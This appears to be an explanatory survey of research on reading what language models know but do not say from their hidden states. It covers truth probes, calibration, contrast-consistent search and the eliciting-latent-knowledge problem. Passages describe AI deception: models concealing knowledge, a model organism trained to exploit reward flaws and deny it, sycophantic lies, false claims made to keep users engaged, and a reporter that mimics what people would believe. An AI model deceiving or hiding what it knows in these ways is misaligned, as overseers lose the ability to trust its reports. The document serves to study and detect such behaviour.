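# Can internal representations reveal what a language model knows but does not say?

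## What does it mean for a model to know something it does not say?

A large language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time. To choose each fragment, it computes many intermediate numbers that its users never see. Latent knowledge is information that researchers can recover from those numbers even though the model's answer omits or contradicts it. Research on latent knowledge belongs to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Much of the interest comes from AI safety, where people want a way to check a model's answers without asking the model again.

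Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small language model whether a series of conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did. The model answered YES every time, but a simple classifier given only the model's internal numbers could tell most of the valid conclusions from the invalid ones. To decide whether this counts as knowledge, we first need to explain how a model gets from a question to an answer.

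### How a model produces an answer

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, give the example of "Colosseum", which the open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits into four. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vector then passes through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as two additions:

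new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, but not later ones. The feed-forward part transforms each token's vector separately. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation.

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the hidden state into one score for every token in the model's vocabulary. A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The program then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the computation again for the next token.

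Suppose a program answers a question by choosing between the tokens YES and NO and printing the one with the higher score. It prints YES whenever the output margin, the score for YES minus the score for NO, is above zero. The margin can rise and fall with the evidence while staying above zero, so the answer is always YES.

### What a probe is

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as truth, from a model's hidden states without changing the model. The usual kind multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into a probability. Researchers collect hidden states for statements whose truth they already know, fit the weights on some of them, and test the probe on the rest. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, which is called a truth direction if true and false statements separate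 along it.

Probing predates the current interest in truthfulness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates its heyday to 2016–2019, when researchers trained probes to recover grammatical categories or sentence length from a layer's activations. That work found many kinds of information in activations and started a lasting dispute about what such findings prove.

Yonatan Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) explains that a complicated probe may compute the property itself from other information in the hidden state, which is why researchers prefer simple probes. But even a simple probe shows only that the information is available, and the model may not use it. Testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention, such as activation patching, which Lincroft and colleagues built their tool around. Researchers run the model on "The Eiffel Tower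 is in", save a hidden state, and paste it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the output changes from Rome to Paris, that hidden state was enough to cause the change.

### Four places to look

Researchers can look for what a model knows in four places: its hidden states, its output probabilities, repeated samples of its output, and what the model says. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) compare the methods by the access and compute they need.

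Probing hidden states adds almost no computation to running the model, but it requires access to the model's internals, which providers of closed models generally do not give. Output probabilities also come from a single run and require only the token scores. Researchers can read the probability of the answer itself, or show the model its own answer and read the probability it assigns to the word "True".

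Repeated sampling requires only the model's text output. The researcher asks the same question many times, using one full run per sample, and measures how often the answers agree. This comparison should be based on meaning, since "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer. Asking the model how sure it is takes the least computation, but its stated confidence comes from the same text-producing process as the answer. Lin and colleagues point out that stated confidence may match the model's accuracy on average without reflecting its internal state on a particular question.

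Three of the quantities involved form a chain. The final hidden state fixes the scores, and the scores fix the most probable answer. Information about the right answer can disappear at either step, and no step can add any. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, write this as

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

where Z is the right answer, R the final hidden state, S the scores, Ẑ the answer chosen, and H the uncertainty that remains about Z once one has seen the item after the bar.

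They add a small counterexample. Suppose the right answer is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The model always gives answer 0 a score of 0, and gives answer 1 a score of −2 when the right answer is 0 and −1 when it is 1. The model chooses the answer with the higher score, so it always chooses 0 and is wrong half the time. But the score for answer 1 always reveals the right answer. A probe on the hidden state would be correct on every one of the model's errors without finding anything the scores didn't already show. A probe that beats the printed answer is therefore fairly weak evidence of hidden knowledge, and comparing the probe with the scores is more informative.

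### Calibration and AUROC

There are two standard ways to measure how good each of these signals is, and they often give different results. Suppose three models answer the same ten questions. Each gets six right and attaches a confidence to every answer.

| Model | Confidence it gives | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on all ten answers | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 80% on five answers (four right), 40% on the other five (two right) | 0 | 0.71 |
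| C | 99% on the six right answers, 95% on the four wrong ones | 0.39 | 1.00 |

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. For model C, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.95, or about 0.39. Putting all of C's answers into a single group lowers it to 0.37, so the result depends somewhat on the grouping.

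AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Model B scores the right answer higher in 12 of these pairs and ties in 10, so its AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 17/24.

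Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help identify its mistakes, a problem Lin and colleagues also warn about. Model C is badly overconfident, yet a cutoff at 97% would catch every error. C is also easier to fix, because we can rescale its scores once we know how they relate to its accuracy, while rescaling A's constant 60% would still not separate right answers from wrong ones. For a probe, the task is to separate true statements from false ones instead. If a model always says YES, its printed answers have an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

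### A working definition of "knows"

Villuri and colleagues offer a definition that fits these tools. A model knows the right verdict at a given layer to the degree that a simple (linear) observer can predict it from the hidden state there, and expresses the verdict to the degree that such an observer can predict it from the answer. The observer must be simple because the hidden states also carry the question. An observer with unlimited computing power could solve the problem from scratch, and the model would then count as knowing the answer to any question it had read.

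Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, use a related definition for facts about the world, based on ranking. They collect correct and plausible but incorrect answers to a question, then calculate the fraction of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. A single generated answer would be a poor test because it depends on how the question is phrased and how tokens are chosen, and a model may print a wrong answer even when it gives a correct one a higher probability overall. The score can be external, using only output probabilities, or internal, using hidden states. They say a model has hidden knowledge when an internal score ranks answers better than every external score, by more than chance would explain. That is a stricter standard than outperforming the printed answer, and Ravulapalli and Chadha's counterexample would not meet it.

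Both definitions leave out much of what people ordinarily mean by knowing. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) translates five philosophical accounts of knowledge into conditions on language models. One treats knowledge as true belief, but requires that the model also believe whatever follows from the claim and nothing that contradicts it. On this account, a model that does not know that Lionel Messi lives in Miami may not count as knowing that he plays for Inter Miami. Another account requires a justification, and another requires that the belief arise from aiming at the truth, which would exclude lucky guesses. A high probe score on one set of questions does not show that a model meets these conditions, or the tests that philosophers set for belief. When Fierro and colleagues surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists, the two groups preferred different definitions.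 The working definition is best taken as a claim about what an outside observer can recover, which is measurable but narrower than the word "knows" suggests.

### Four reasons for a gap

When a model gives a false answer, the answer alone rarely shows whether the model has the correct information or why it left that information out. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. The same sentence could have any of three causes. The model may have no accurate information, in which case there is no latent knowledge to find. It may have the contrary evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may make the false claim because doing so serves an objective, such as keeping the user engaged.

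When a model's answers don't match what it represents internally, the most benign explanation is a faulty readout, in which the model computes the right verdict but fails to carry it through to the output token. This mostly explains the always-YES model. Villuri and colleagues distinguish two versions. In the first, the output margin ranks the cases well but is always on the same side of zero. In the second, the margin carries no signal, although a probe finds one. They call the second version "concealment", an unfortunate name for a geometric mismatch that involves no intent. If adjusting the output scores corrects the answers, the fault was in the readout.

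A model can learn to overstate its certainty, which changes how sure it sounds but may not change its answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites measurements on instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time whether they were right or wrong. Probes on the same items distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the models' stated confidence did. Lin and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences probably contributes to this overconfidence, since models that learn from reward scores may come to favour confident wording.

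Sometimes a model doesn't say what it knows because it is following an instruction or playing a role. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced models trained to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Probes usually recovered the model's knowledge whatever its output was, especially from the middle layers. The researchers had considered beforehand that a truthful persona's knowledge might be present only in contexts where that persona is speaking, in which case probes would have found nothing in Bob's contexts. Instructions can produce a similar gap between knowledge and output. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers converted intermediate hidden states into token scores and found traces of facts that the model was told not to reveal.

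Deliberate concealment is the hardest of the four to establish. Shi and colleagues require evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the listener as a way to advance it, and selects its output for that reason. Researchers often study concealment with model organisms, which are models trained to have a known behaviour or secret. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) worked with one that exploits flaws in its reward system and that its trainers taught never to admit this when asked. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that if training, prompting or surrounding software already explains a deception, the behaviour is not evidence that the model has a further goal of its own. A model organism can therefore show whether a detection method works on a secret of that kind, but it is much weaker evidence that models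 form such secrets on their own.

### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Any method that learns from human labels faces one difficulty, whatever the reason a model doesn't say what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates it with an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. A predictor takes in camera footage and a candidate plan of action and forecasts what the camera will show. People rate the forecast videos, and the system searches for plans whose videos earn high ratings. Some plans will tamper with the camera so that the diamond appears safe after a thief has taken it. People will rate the videos of these plans highly, but the predictor must in some form represent the tampering to forecast the footage correctly.

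The obvious remedy is to add a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Designers would train it on situations simple enough that people are sure of the answer, and hope that its answers stay honest in harder ones.

Two very different reporters would do well in that training. A direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond. A human simulator takes the video and the plan and works out what a person would conclude from them. In the training situations people are right, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Their answers differ only when tampering is good enough to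 fool people, which is the situation the reporter was meant to handle. If the labels contain mistakes, training favors the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes and so fits the labels better.

Christiano and colleagues assume for the argument that the predictor reasons with a tidy network of probabilities, and they concede that no real model is so neat. They argue that a method meant to hold in the worst case should at least work in a simple one, and that messier models would probably be harder. That seems fair, but the argument shows only that training could produce a human simulator, not how often it would. They call it "not obvious" whether training would produce a human simulator or a model that reports what the predictor knows.

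A probe trained on human labels may find a direction that tracks what is true or one that tracks what people believe is true, because the two coincide on questions that people answer correctly. Villuri and colleagues avoided this problem by using logic exercises, where the construction of each item determines whether the conclusion follows, so the labels don't depend on anyone's opinion. Labels of this kind aren't available for questions that no person can check.

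## How is a truth signal read from hidden states?

Researchers fitting a truth probe must choose the statements, token, layer and fitting method. Much of the disagreement about what probes find comes from these choices.

### The procedure

Researchers start with statements labelled true or false. For *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) assembled 6,084 sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They made most of these from tables of facts. For example, they used one row to write "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", then swapped in the value from another row to write the false "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". True and false sentences built this way look alike, so a classifier can't tell them apart by style alone.

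Researchers must also choose which token's hidden state to read. A hidden state contains nothing about later words, so most read the last token of the statement, often the full stop. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used activation patching to check where the relevant information lies. They gave Llama-2-13B two worked examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". Then they replaced hidden states, one at a time, with those from a run in which the city was Toronto. Three groups of replacements pushed the output towards TRUE. The first group, over the city's name, probably carried the city's identity. The second, at the end of the prompt, already encoded the answer word. Marks and Tegmark looked for truth in the third group, over the statement's last word and full stop.

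To choose a layer, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, looked for the highest ratio of the distance between the true and false groups to the spread within each group. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, this was layer 12. In the older Llama-2-7B, only one topic showed a clear peak at any layer. The best layer also depends on the task. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted a probe at every layer and found that true and false statements separate in early to middle layers for simple facts, but much later for sums such as "37 + 15 = 52".

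Fitting comes next. Poulis and colleagues subtract the average hidden state from each example and then use logistic regression:

p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

Here x is the centred hidden state, w the list of weights, and w·x the weighted sum. Training adjusts w until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, and w is then the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark also tried something simpler that needs no training:

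w = (average hidden state of true statements) − (average hidden state of false statements)

An example with two-number hidden states shows how these methods can give different results. Suppose a true statement shifts the hidden state by (2, 0) and a false one by (−2, 0). Length is unrelated to truth, but it also shifts the hidden state, by (1, 1) for a long statement and (−1, −1) for a short one.

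| Statement | Hidden state | Score with w = (4, 0) | Score with w = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, long | (3, 1) | 12 | 2 |
| True, short | (1, −1) | 4 | 2 |
| False, long | (−1, 1) | −4 | −2 |
| False, short | (−3, −1) | −12 | −2 |

The true statements average (2, 0) and the false ones (−2, 0), so the difference of means is (4, 0), which lies along the truth axis. Logistic regression, if trained for long enough, turns towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the groups, which is (1, −1). Length cancels out along that direction. Both probes classify all four statements correctly, although their directions are 45 degrees apart.

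The disagreement matters when someone adds the direction to a hidden state to change the model's behaviour. Suppose we start with the average false statement, at (−2, 0), and add just enough of each direction for the probe to score it like the average true one. The difference of means moves it to (2, 0), where the true statements are centred. Logistic regression moves it to (0, −2), which is only halfway there along the truth axis and is also shifted along an unrelated axis.

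For classification alone, the choice between a difference of means and logistic regression seems to matter little. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, computed a difference of means from only 50 multiple-choice questions, and logistic regression on the same examples came within about two percentage points of it. The choice of which hidden states to compare mattered more. Subtracting the hidden state for a question alone from the one for the question with its correct answer gave a very consistent direction, but that direction mostly encoded the presence of an answer. On school science questions with four options, it picked the right option 35% of the time in a small Qwen model. Subtracting the average hidden state for wrong answers instead raised this to 61%.

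The last step is to test the probe. A random split of one dataset shows whether the probe works on new statements of the same kind. Azaria and Mitchell used a harder test, training on five topics and testing on the sixth, so that the probe could not learn patterns specific to the test topic, such as chemical elements.

### From the first classifiers to changed verdicts

Azaria and Mitchell expected that a model could produce a false sentence and still represent it internally as false, because a model generates each token before the rest of the sentence exists. Once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", few true endings remain, so it may write a false one, and the sentence can be recognized as false only when it is complete.

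"The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) trained a small neural network, rather than a linear probe, to classify statements as true or false from the hidden states of OPT-6.7b and Llama-2-7b. On topics left out of training, its average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for OPT and 83% for Llama. When OPT was given a few labelled examples and asked to judge the statements itself, it did barely better than guessing, at about 54%. The probability a model assigns to a sentence is also a poor guide to truth, because it depends heavily on sentence length and word frequency. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" almost 18,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates", while the classifier scored their likelihood of being true at 0.03 and 0.62 respectively.

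Accuracy was lower on 245 sentences that OPT wrote, between 56% and 64% depending on the layer. It rose to about 71% at best after the researchers used some of those sentences to choose a better cutoff. These sentences are closer to the intended use than the template sentences are, so the drop deserves some weight.

Marks and Tegmark tested whether such classifiers detect truth or something correlated with it. They wrote datasets of simple statements about city locations, Spanish translations and number comparisons, along with versions containing "not", "and" or "or". Probes trained on number comparisons ("larger than" and "smaller than" together) classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2. This is one of the more persuasive results in the field because the two topics share almost no vocabulary.

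Their second test was an intervention. They gave the model two labelled translations and a third to judge, and added a truth direction to the hidden states at the end of the third statement if it was false, or subtracted the direction if it was true. They measured the effect of adding it as

effect = (gap after − gap before) / (gap for true statements − gap before)

where the gap is P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), averaged over statements. An effect of 0 means that nothing changed, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels real truths. The formula for the opposite change swaps true and false.

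| Direction taken from | Method | False to true, 13B | True to false, 13B | False to true, 70B | True to false, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Directions learned from statements about cities could therefore reverse the model's verdicts on statements about Spanish words. In the 13B model, the difference-of-means direction had a much stronger effect than the one from logistic regression, as expected from the example with length.

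Marks and Tegmark took the direction in the bottom row from non-factual text ending in either a very likely or a fairly unlikely word, so it should have been unrelated to truth. Its strong effect in the 13B model puzzled them. One possible reason is that truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish statements, so shifting a statement towards "plausible" may have much the same effect as shifting it towards "true". The intervention shows that these directions can change an answer, but it doesn't cleanly separate truth from plausibility. The section after next covers whether the model ordinarily relies on the direction when it answers.

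### Ruling out simpler explanations

A hidden state in these models contains thousands of numbers, so a classifier trained on it has thousands of weights and can find patterns in almost any data. Bao and colleagues therefore replaced all of Llama-3.1-8B's weights with random ones and repeated the procedure on statements about animals. Four kinds of probe reached AUROCs of 0.50, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.58 with the random weights, and all four reached 1.0 with the trained weights.

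The model with random weights had the same architecture, received the same words and was tested with the same probes, so the separation must come from what the trained model learned. However, the control covers only one topic in one model, and it does not show what the model learned. The separation could reflect which words belong together or what people commonly say, since a model with random weights would not have learned these either.

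Other checks address some of the remaining alternative explanations. When Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the true and false labels, their classifier fitted only 62.5% of its own training data, against 86.4% with the real labels, so it could not simply memorise the examples. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on the wording of Marks and Tegmark's statements, without a language model. These classifiers did little better than chance on most of the datasets. One trained on statements about cities and their negations scored 0.50 on negated statements about Spanish translations, compared with 0.96 and 0.99 for the published probes.

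Plausibility is harder to rule out, because true sentences are usually more likely than false ones. Negated sentences help separate the two. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most likely country is France, which makes the sentence false. In Llama-2-70B, truth and probability correlate at −0.63 for negated city statements and at −0.89 for negated translations. Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on such data, while truth probes trained with some negations did well. So the hidden states contain truth-related information beyond plausibility. But the human-simulator problem remains. Marks and Tegmark concede that they can't use their simple, uncontroversial statements to distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

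### Why "not" turns a probe upside down

Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on sentences containing the word "not". Poulis and colleagues studied this failure layer by layer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained probes on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". By layer 4 the probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements. But from layer 4 to layer 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they scored nearly every false statement as more likely to be true than nearly every true one. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both kinds of statement.

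An AUROC of 0 means that the probe separated true from false statements perfectly but with the labels reversed, whereas a probe with no information would score about 0.5. This probe had probably learned to detect whether the city and the country belong together, which makes an affirmative statement true and a negated one false.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, describe the pattern with two directions. One, G, separates true from false whatever the form of the sentence. The other, P, reverses when the sentence contains a negation. In simplified form:

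hidden state = average + t·G + t·n·P

where t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and n is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Affirmative statements then separate along G + P and negated ones along G − P. A probe that sees only affirmative statements learns G + P. If G and P are at right angles, its score for a negated statement is t times (|G|² − |P|²), where the bars denote length. Suppose G has length 1 and P has length 2. The probe scores a true affirmative statement at 1 + 4 = 5 and a true negated one at 1 − 4 = −3, which is the inverted verdict. With the lengths exchanged, the negated statement scores 3 and the probe works.

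Measurements by Poulis and colleagues fit this picture fairly well. At layer 7, P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and G for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third, and by the middle layers G dominated. Poulis and colleagues argue that the two-direction pattern is a stage in the computation, not a permanent feature of how models represent truth.

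Bao and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's limited ability. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and counted the topics on which the probes beat chance on the negations, a lenient standard that requires only an AUROC above 0.5. The probes met it on no topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Some of the failures on Llama-3.1-8B may be due to the choice of layer, because they read it at layer 12, where the two directions were about equal in the instruction-tuned version. Training also matters. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested two models before and after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example responses. Probes fitted to simple statements separated true from false negated statements the wrong way round before fine-tuning (by −1.28 and −1.43 standard deviations) and the right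 way round afterwards (by 0.69 and 3.05).

The remedy is to include negated statements in the training data. Bürger and colleagues estimated G from both affirmative and negated statements and classified simple statements as true or false with 94% accuracy. They also tested the probe on 52 scenarios in which Llama-3-8B itself produces lies after some preliminary context. It detected the lies with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression and 73% for contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels.

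### Other tasks and question formats

Changing the task affects probes less uniformly than negating a statement does. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements and tested them on pairs joined by "and" or "or". The probes did better than chance on both kinds of pair, though on three topics they did clearly worse with "or". The same probes also worked on multiple-choice exam questions, trivia, and questions about a passage in the prompt. On the exam questions, they generally beat probes trained on those questions, perhaps because simple statements give a cleaner signal.

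To test whether the probe was useful, researchers sampled 20 answers to each trivia question from Llama-3.1-8B and kept only those that the probe rated more likely true than false. This kept 80% of the answers and raised the share of correct ones from 55% to 64%. Most of the rejected answers were wrong, but these figures imply that the probe rejected only about a third of all the wrong answers.

Armstrong and colleagues tried something similar and found no improvement. They generated five answers to each trivia question and used a direction learned from science questions to choose among them. This gave 35.3% correct, against 36.0% for the model's ordinary answer and 46.7% for picking a correct answer whenever one of the five was correct. They attribute the result to the mismatch between short multiple-choice answers and longer free-form ones. Another difference between the tests is that a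 filter applied across many questions can gain by rejecting answers to hard questions, while this method has to distinguish between answers to the same question.

The same direction worked well on some multiple-choice tests. Compared with choosing the option with the most probable text, it improved accuracy on high-school biology by about 20 percentage points in two of three small models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, it added 5 to 13 points, while a direction learned from TruthfulQA itself added about 38 to 45. On a sentence-completion test, it lowered accuracy by 11 to 27 points.

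A truth signal is even harder to read when the task needs several steps. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on these statements reached an AUROC of 0.82 on them, but a probe trained on a two-city version reached only 0.57. The hidden states contained information about the longer lists, but not along the direction that worked for the shorter ones. For sums with three operations, even a probe trained on the task did poorly.

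The truth direction also depends on the wording around a statement. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple facts, the truth direction was almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. Probes fitted without the question became much less accurate at some layers when it was added. But the question also helped some probes transfer between tasks, and those trained on one-step sums then classified simple facts almost perfectly. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a similar dependence on context. A probe fitted in one setting scored below chance in another until the researchers fitted it on both.

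### Does the signal survive rewording?

All these transfer tests keep the probe fixed and change the data. If the probe fails, the model may still separate true from false along another direction. To avoid this ambiguity, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained a new probe on each altered version of the data. A drop in accuracy then suggests that the hidden states separate true from false less clearly.

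Researchers added typos and stray punctuation to statements, rearranged them into the word order used by Yoda in *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. They measured the perplexity of each version, which is high when a model finds a text improbable. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had AUROCs of at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original form. With typos, punctuation and odd word order, the AUROC fell roughly in line with the rise in perplexity. It declined similarly in most of the ten models tested, and on exam questions that the model had answered correctly. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, had the steepest decline.

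Haller and colleagues conclude that models hold shallow knowledge tied to familiar phrasing, but that seems too strong for this evidence. Heavy typos and random punctuation make a sentence harder to read, and they acknowledge that some of their alterations are unlike anything a user would write. Translation reduced the AUROC more without raising perplexity, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. The model's own probability that a statement was true also declined, and more steeply than the probes' performance, so the weakness to rewording is not specific to reading internal states.

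Negation did not impair the new probes in these experiments, because they had been trained on negated text. This supports the view that the earlier failures came from the fixed probe and not from missing information. Probes may also handle milder changes of style fairly well. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that a change of register, such as from formal to informal language, left the truth direction in medical questions largely intact, but that negation and a change of source material caused failures.

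### How far one good score goes

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the successes with the failures. The experiments mainly used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and covered five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgments. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But the probes almost entirely failed (AUROC about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, where the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise.

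A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, including the sycophantic lies. So a shared direction existed, and the probes trained on narrower datasets had missed it. Ying and colleagues also removed four such shared directions from the hidden states and trained new probes on what remained. Each new probe still worked on the kind of truth it was trained on but fell towards chance on the others. The hidden states seem to contain both general and specific truth directions, and a probe trained on one dataset probably picks up a mixture of them.

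This also complicates the common argument that directions at wide angles to each other represent different things. Armstrong and colleagues found that directions from different tests were nearly at right angles and inferred that models keep separate notions of correctness. In Ying and colleagues' data, the ordinary angle between two directions explained only 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while a version weighted by how much the hidden states vary along each direction explained 98%. The weighted version amounts to the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so it isn't very surprising that it predicts transfer well. But the result does show that two directions can look unrelated by their angle and still produce similar scores.

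A high score on one dataset, backed by the random-weights and wording controls, is good evidence that training gave the model information that separates those true statements from those false ones, and that a probe can read it at that layer and token. It is weak evidence that the same probe will work on negated statements, longer calculations or another prompt, and even weaker evidence that it will catch lies. If the probe fails to transfer, that is not good evidence that the information is missing. The training data for the probe that detected sycophantic lies included labelled examples of them, and comparable examples may not exist for a kind of deception that nobody has identified.

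## Can knowledge be found without labelled answers?

The probes in the previous section needed labelled statements. For questions that people can't check, labels would be missing or contain mistakes, and a probe fitted to those mistakes could end up like the human simulator in the SmartVault example. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, set out to answer yes-no questions from hidden states alone, without using labels or the model's own answers.

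Contrast-consistent search (CCS) starts from the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. It looks for a direction in the model's hidden states that follows this rule.

### How CCS works

Researchers begin with contrast pairs, which they make by completing each question with both answers, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One version is true, but they don't need to know which. They run the model on both versions and save the hidden state of the last token for each.

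The next step, normalisation, removes the difference between the two hidden states that comes only from one text ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". Suppose the last word adds 5 or −5 to one number in the hidden state, while truth adds 1 or −1 to another. A search for consistent differences would find the effect of the last word before the effect of truth. Burns and colleagues therefore average all the "Yes" hidden states and subtract that average from each of them, then do the same for the "No" hidden states. This removes the 5 and the −5. The effect of truth remains if "Yes" is the right answer to about half the questions, because its contributions then average to about zero within each group. If "Yes" were always right, the subtraction would remove the effect of truth as well.

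A linear probe then turns each normalised hidden state into a number between 0 and 1, using the same formula as logistic regression. Call the number for the "Yes" version p+ and the number for the "No" version p−. Training adjusts the probe's weights to minimise this loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = (p+ − (1 − p−))² + min(p+, p−)²

| p+ | p− | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
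| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The consistency term is small when the two numbers add up to one. A probe that gives 0.5 to everything would meet that condition, so the confidence term pushes the smaller number towards zero. The consistency term is still needed because the confidence term would also be small for a probe that rates both versions as false.

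To answer a question, CCS checks whether the average of p+ and 1 − p− is above 0.5, which happens exactly when p+ is larger than p−. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) points out that the answer therefore depends only on the difference between the two hidden states. The paper also advises against reading p+ and p− as probabilities. On one dataset, a CCS probe on one part of a model gave confident outputs but was right 52% of the time, while a probe on another part gave outputs close to 0.5 and was right 98% of the time.

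The loss also doesn't determine whether a high output means true or false. A probe that gives every true version 1 and every false version 0 has the same loss as one that does the reverse. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) proves a similar result for a related method. Paired statements determine the truth axis only up to its sign, because the method uses the fact that two statements differ in truth value, but not which one is true. Burns and colleagues suggest that sentences joined by "and" could determine the sign in principle, but in their tests they tried both signs and reported the more accurate one. Choosing the sign this way requires labels and raises even a worthless probe's accuracy slightly above 50%.

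### How well it worked

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and questions about short passages. They compared CCS with zero-shot answers, in which the model sees no examples and its answer is the option it gives the higher probability. They also calibrated these answers by moving the cutoff until half of them fell on each side, which could correct a model that always answers YES.

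| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 62.8% |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 67.2% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| Logistic regression with labels | 83.7% |

These averages leave out T0, whose training had included most of the datasets. Much of CCS's four-point lead over calibrated answers comes from one model, T5, where CCS scored 71.5% and calibrated answers scored 58.8%. Across the other four models, the lead is just under two points. CCS's accuracy also varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt.

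A better test of latent knowledge is whether CCS stays accurate when the model's answers get worse. Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions in front of each prompt, expecting the model to imitate the errors. Most models were unaffected, but in UnifiedQA calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

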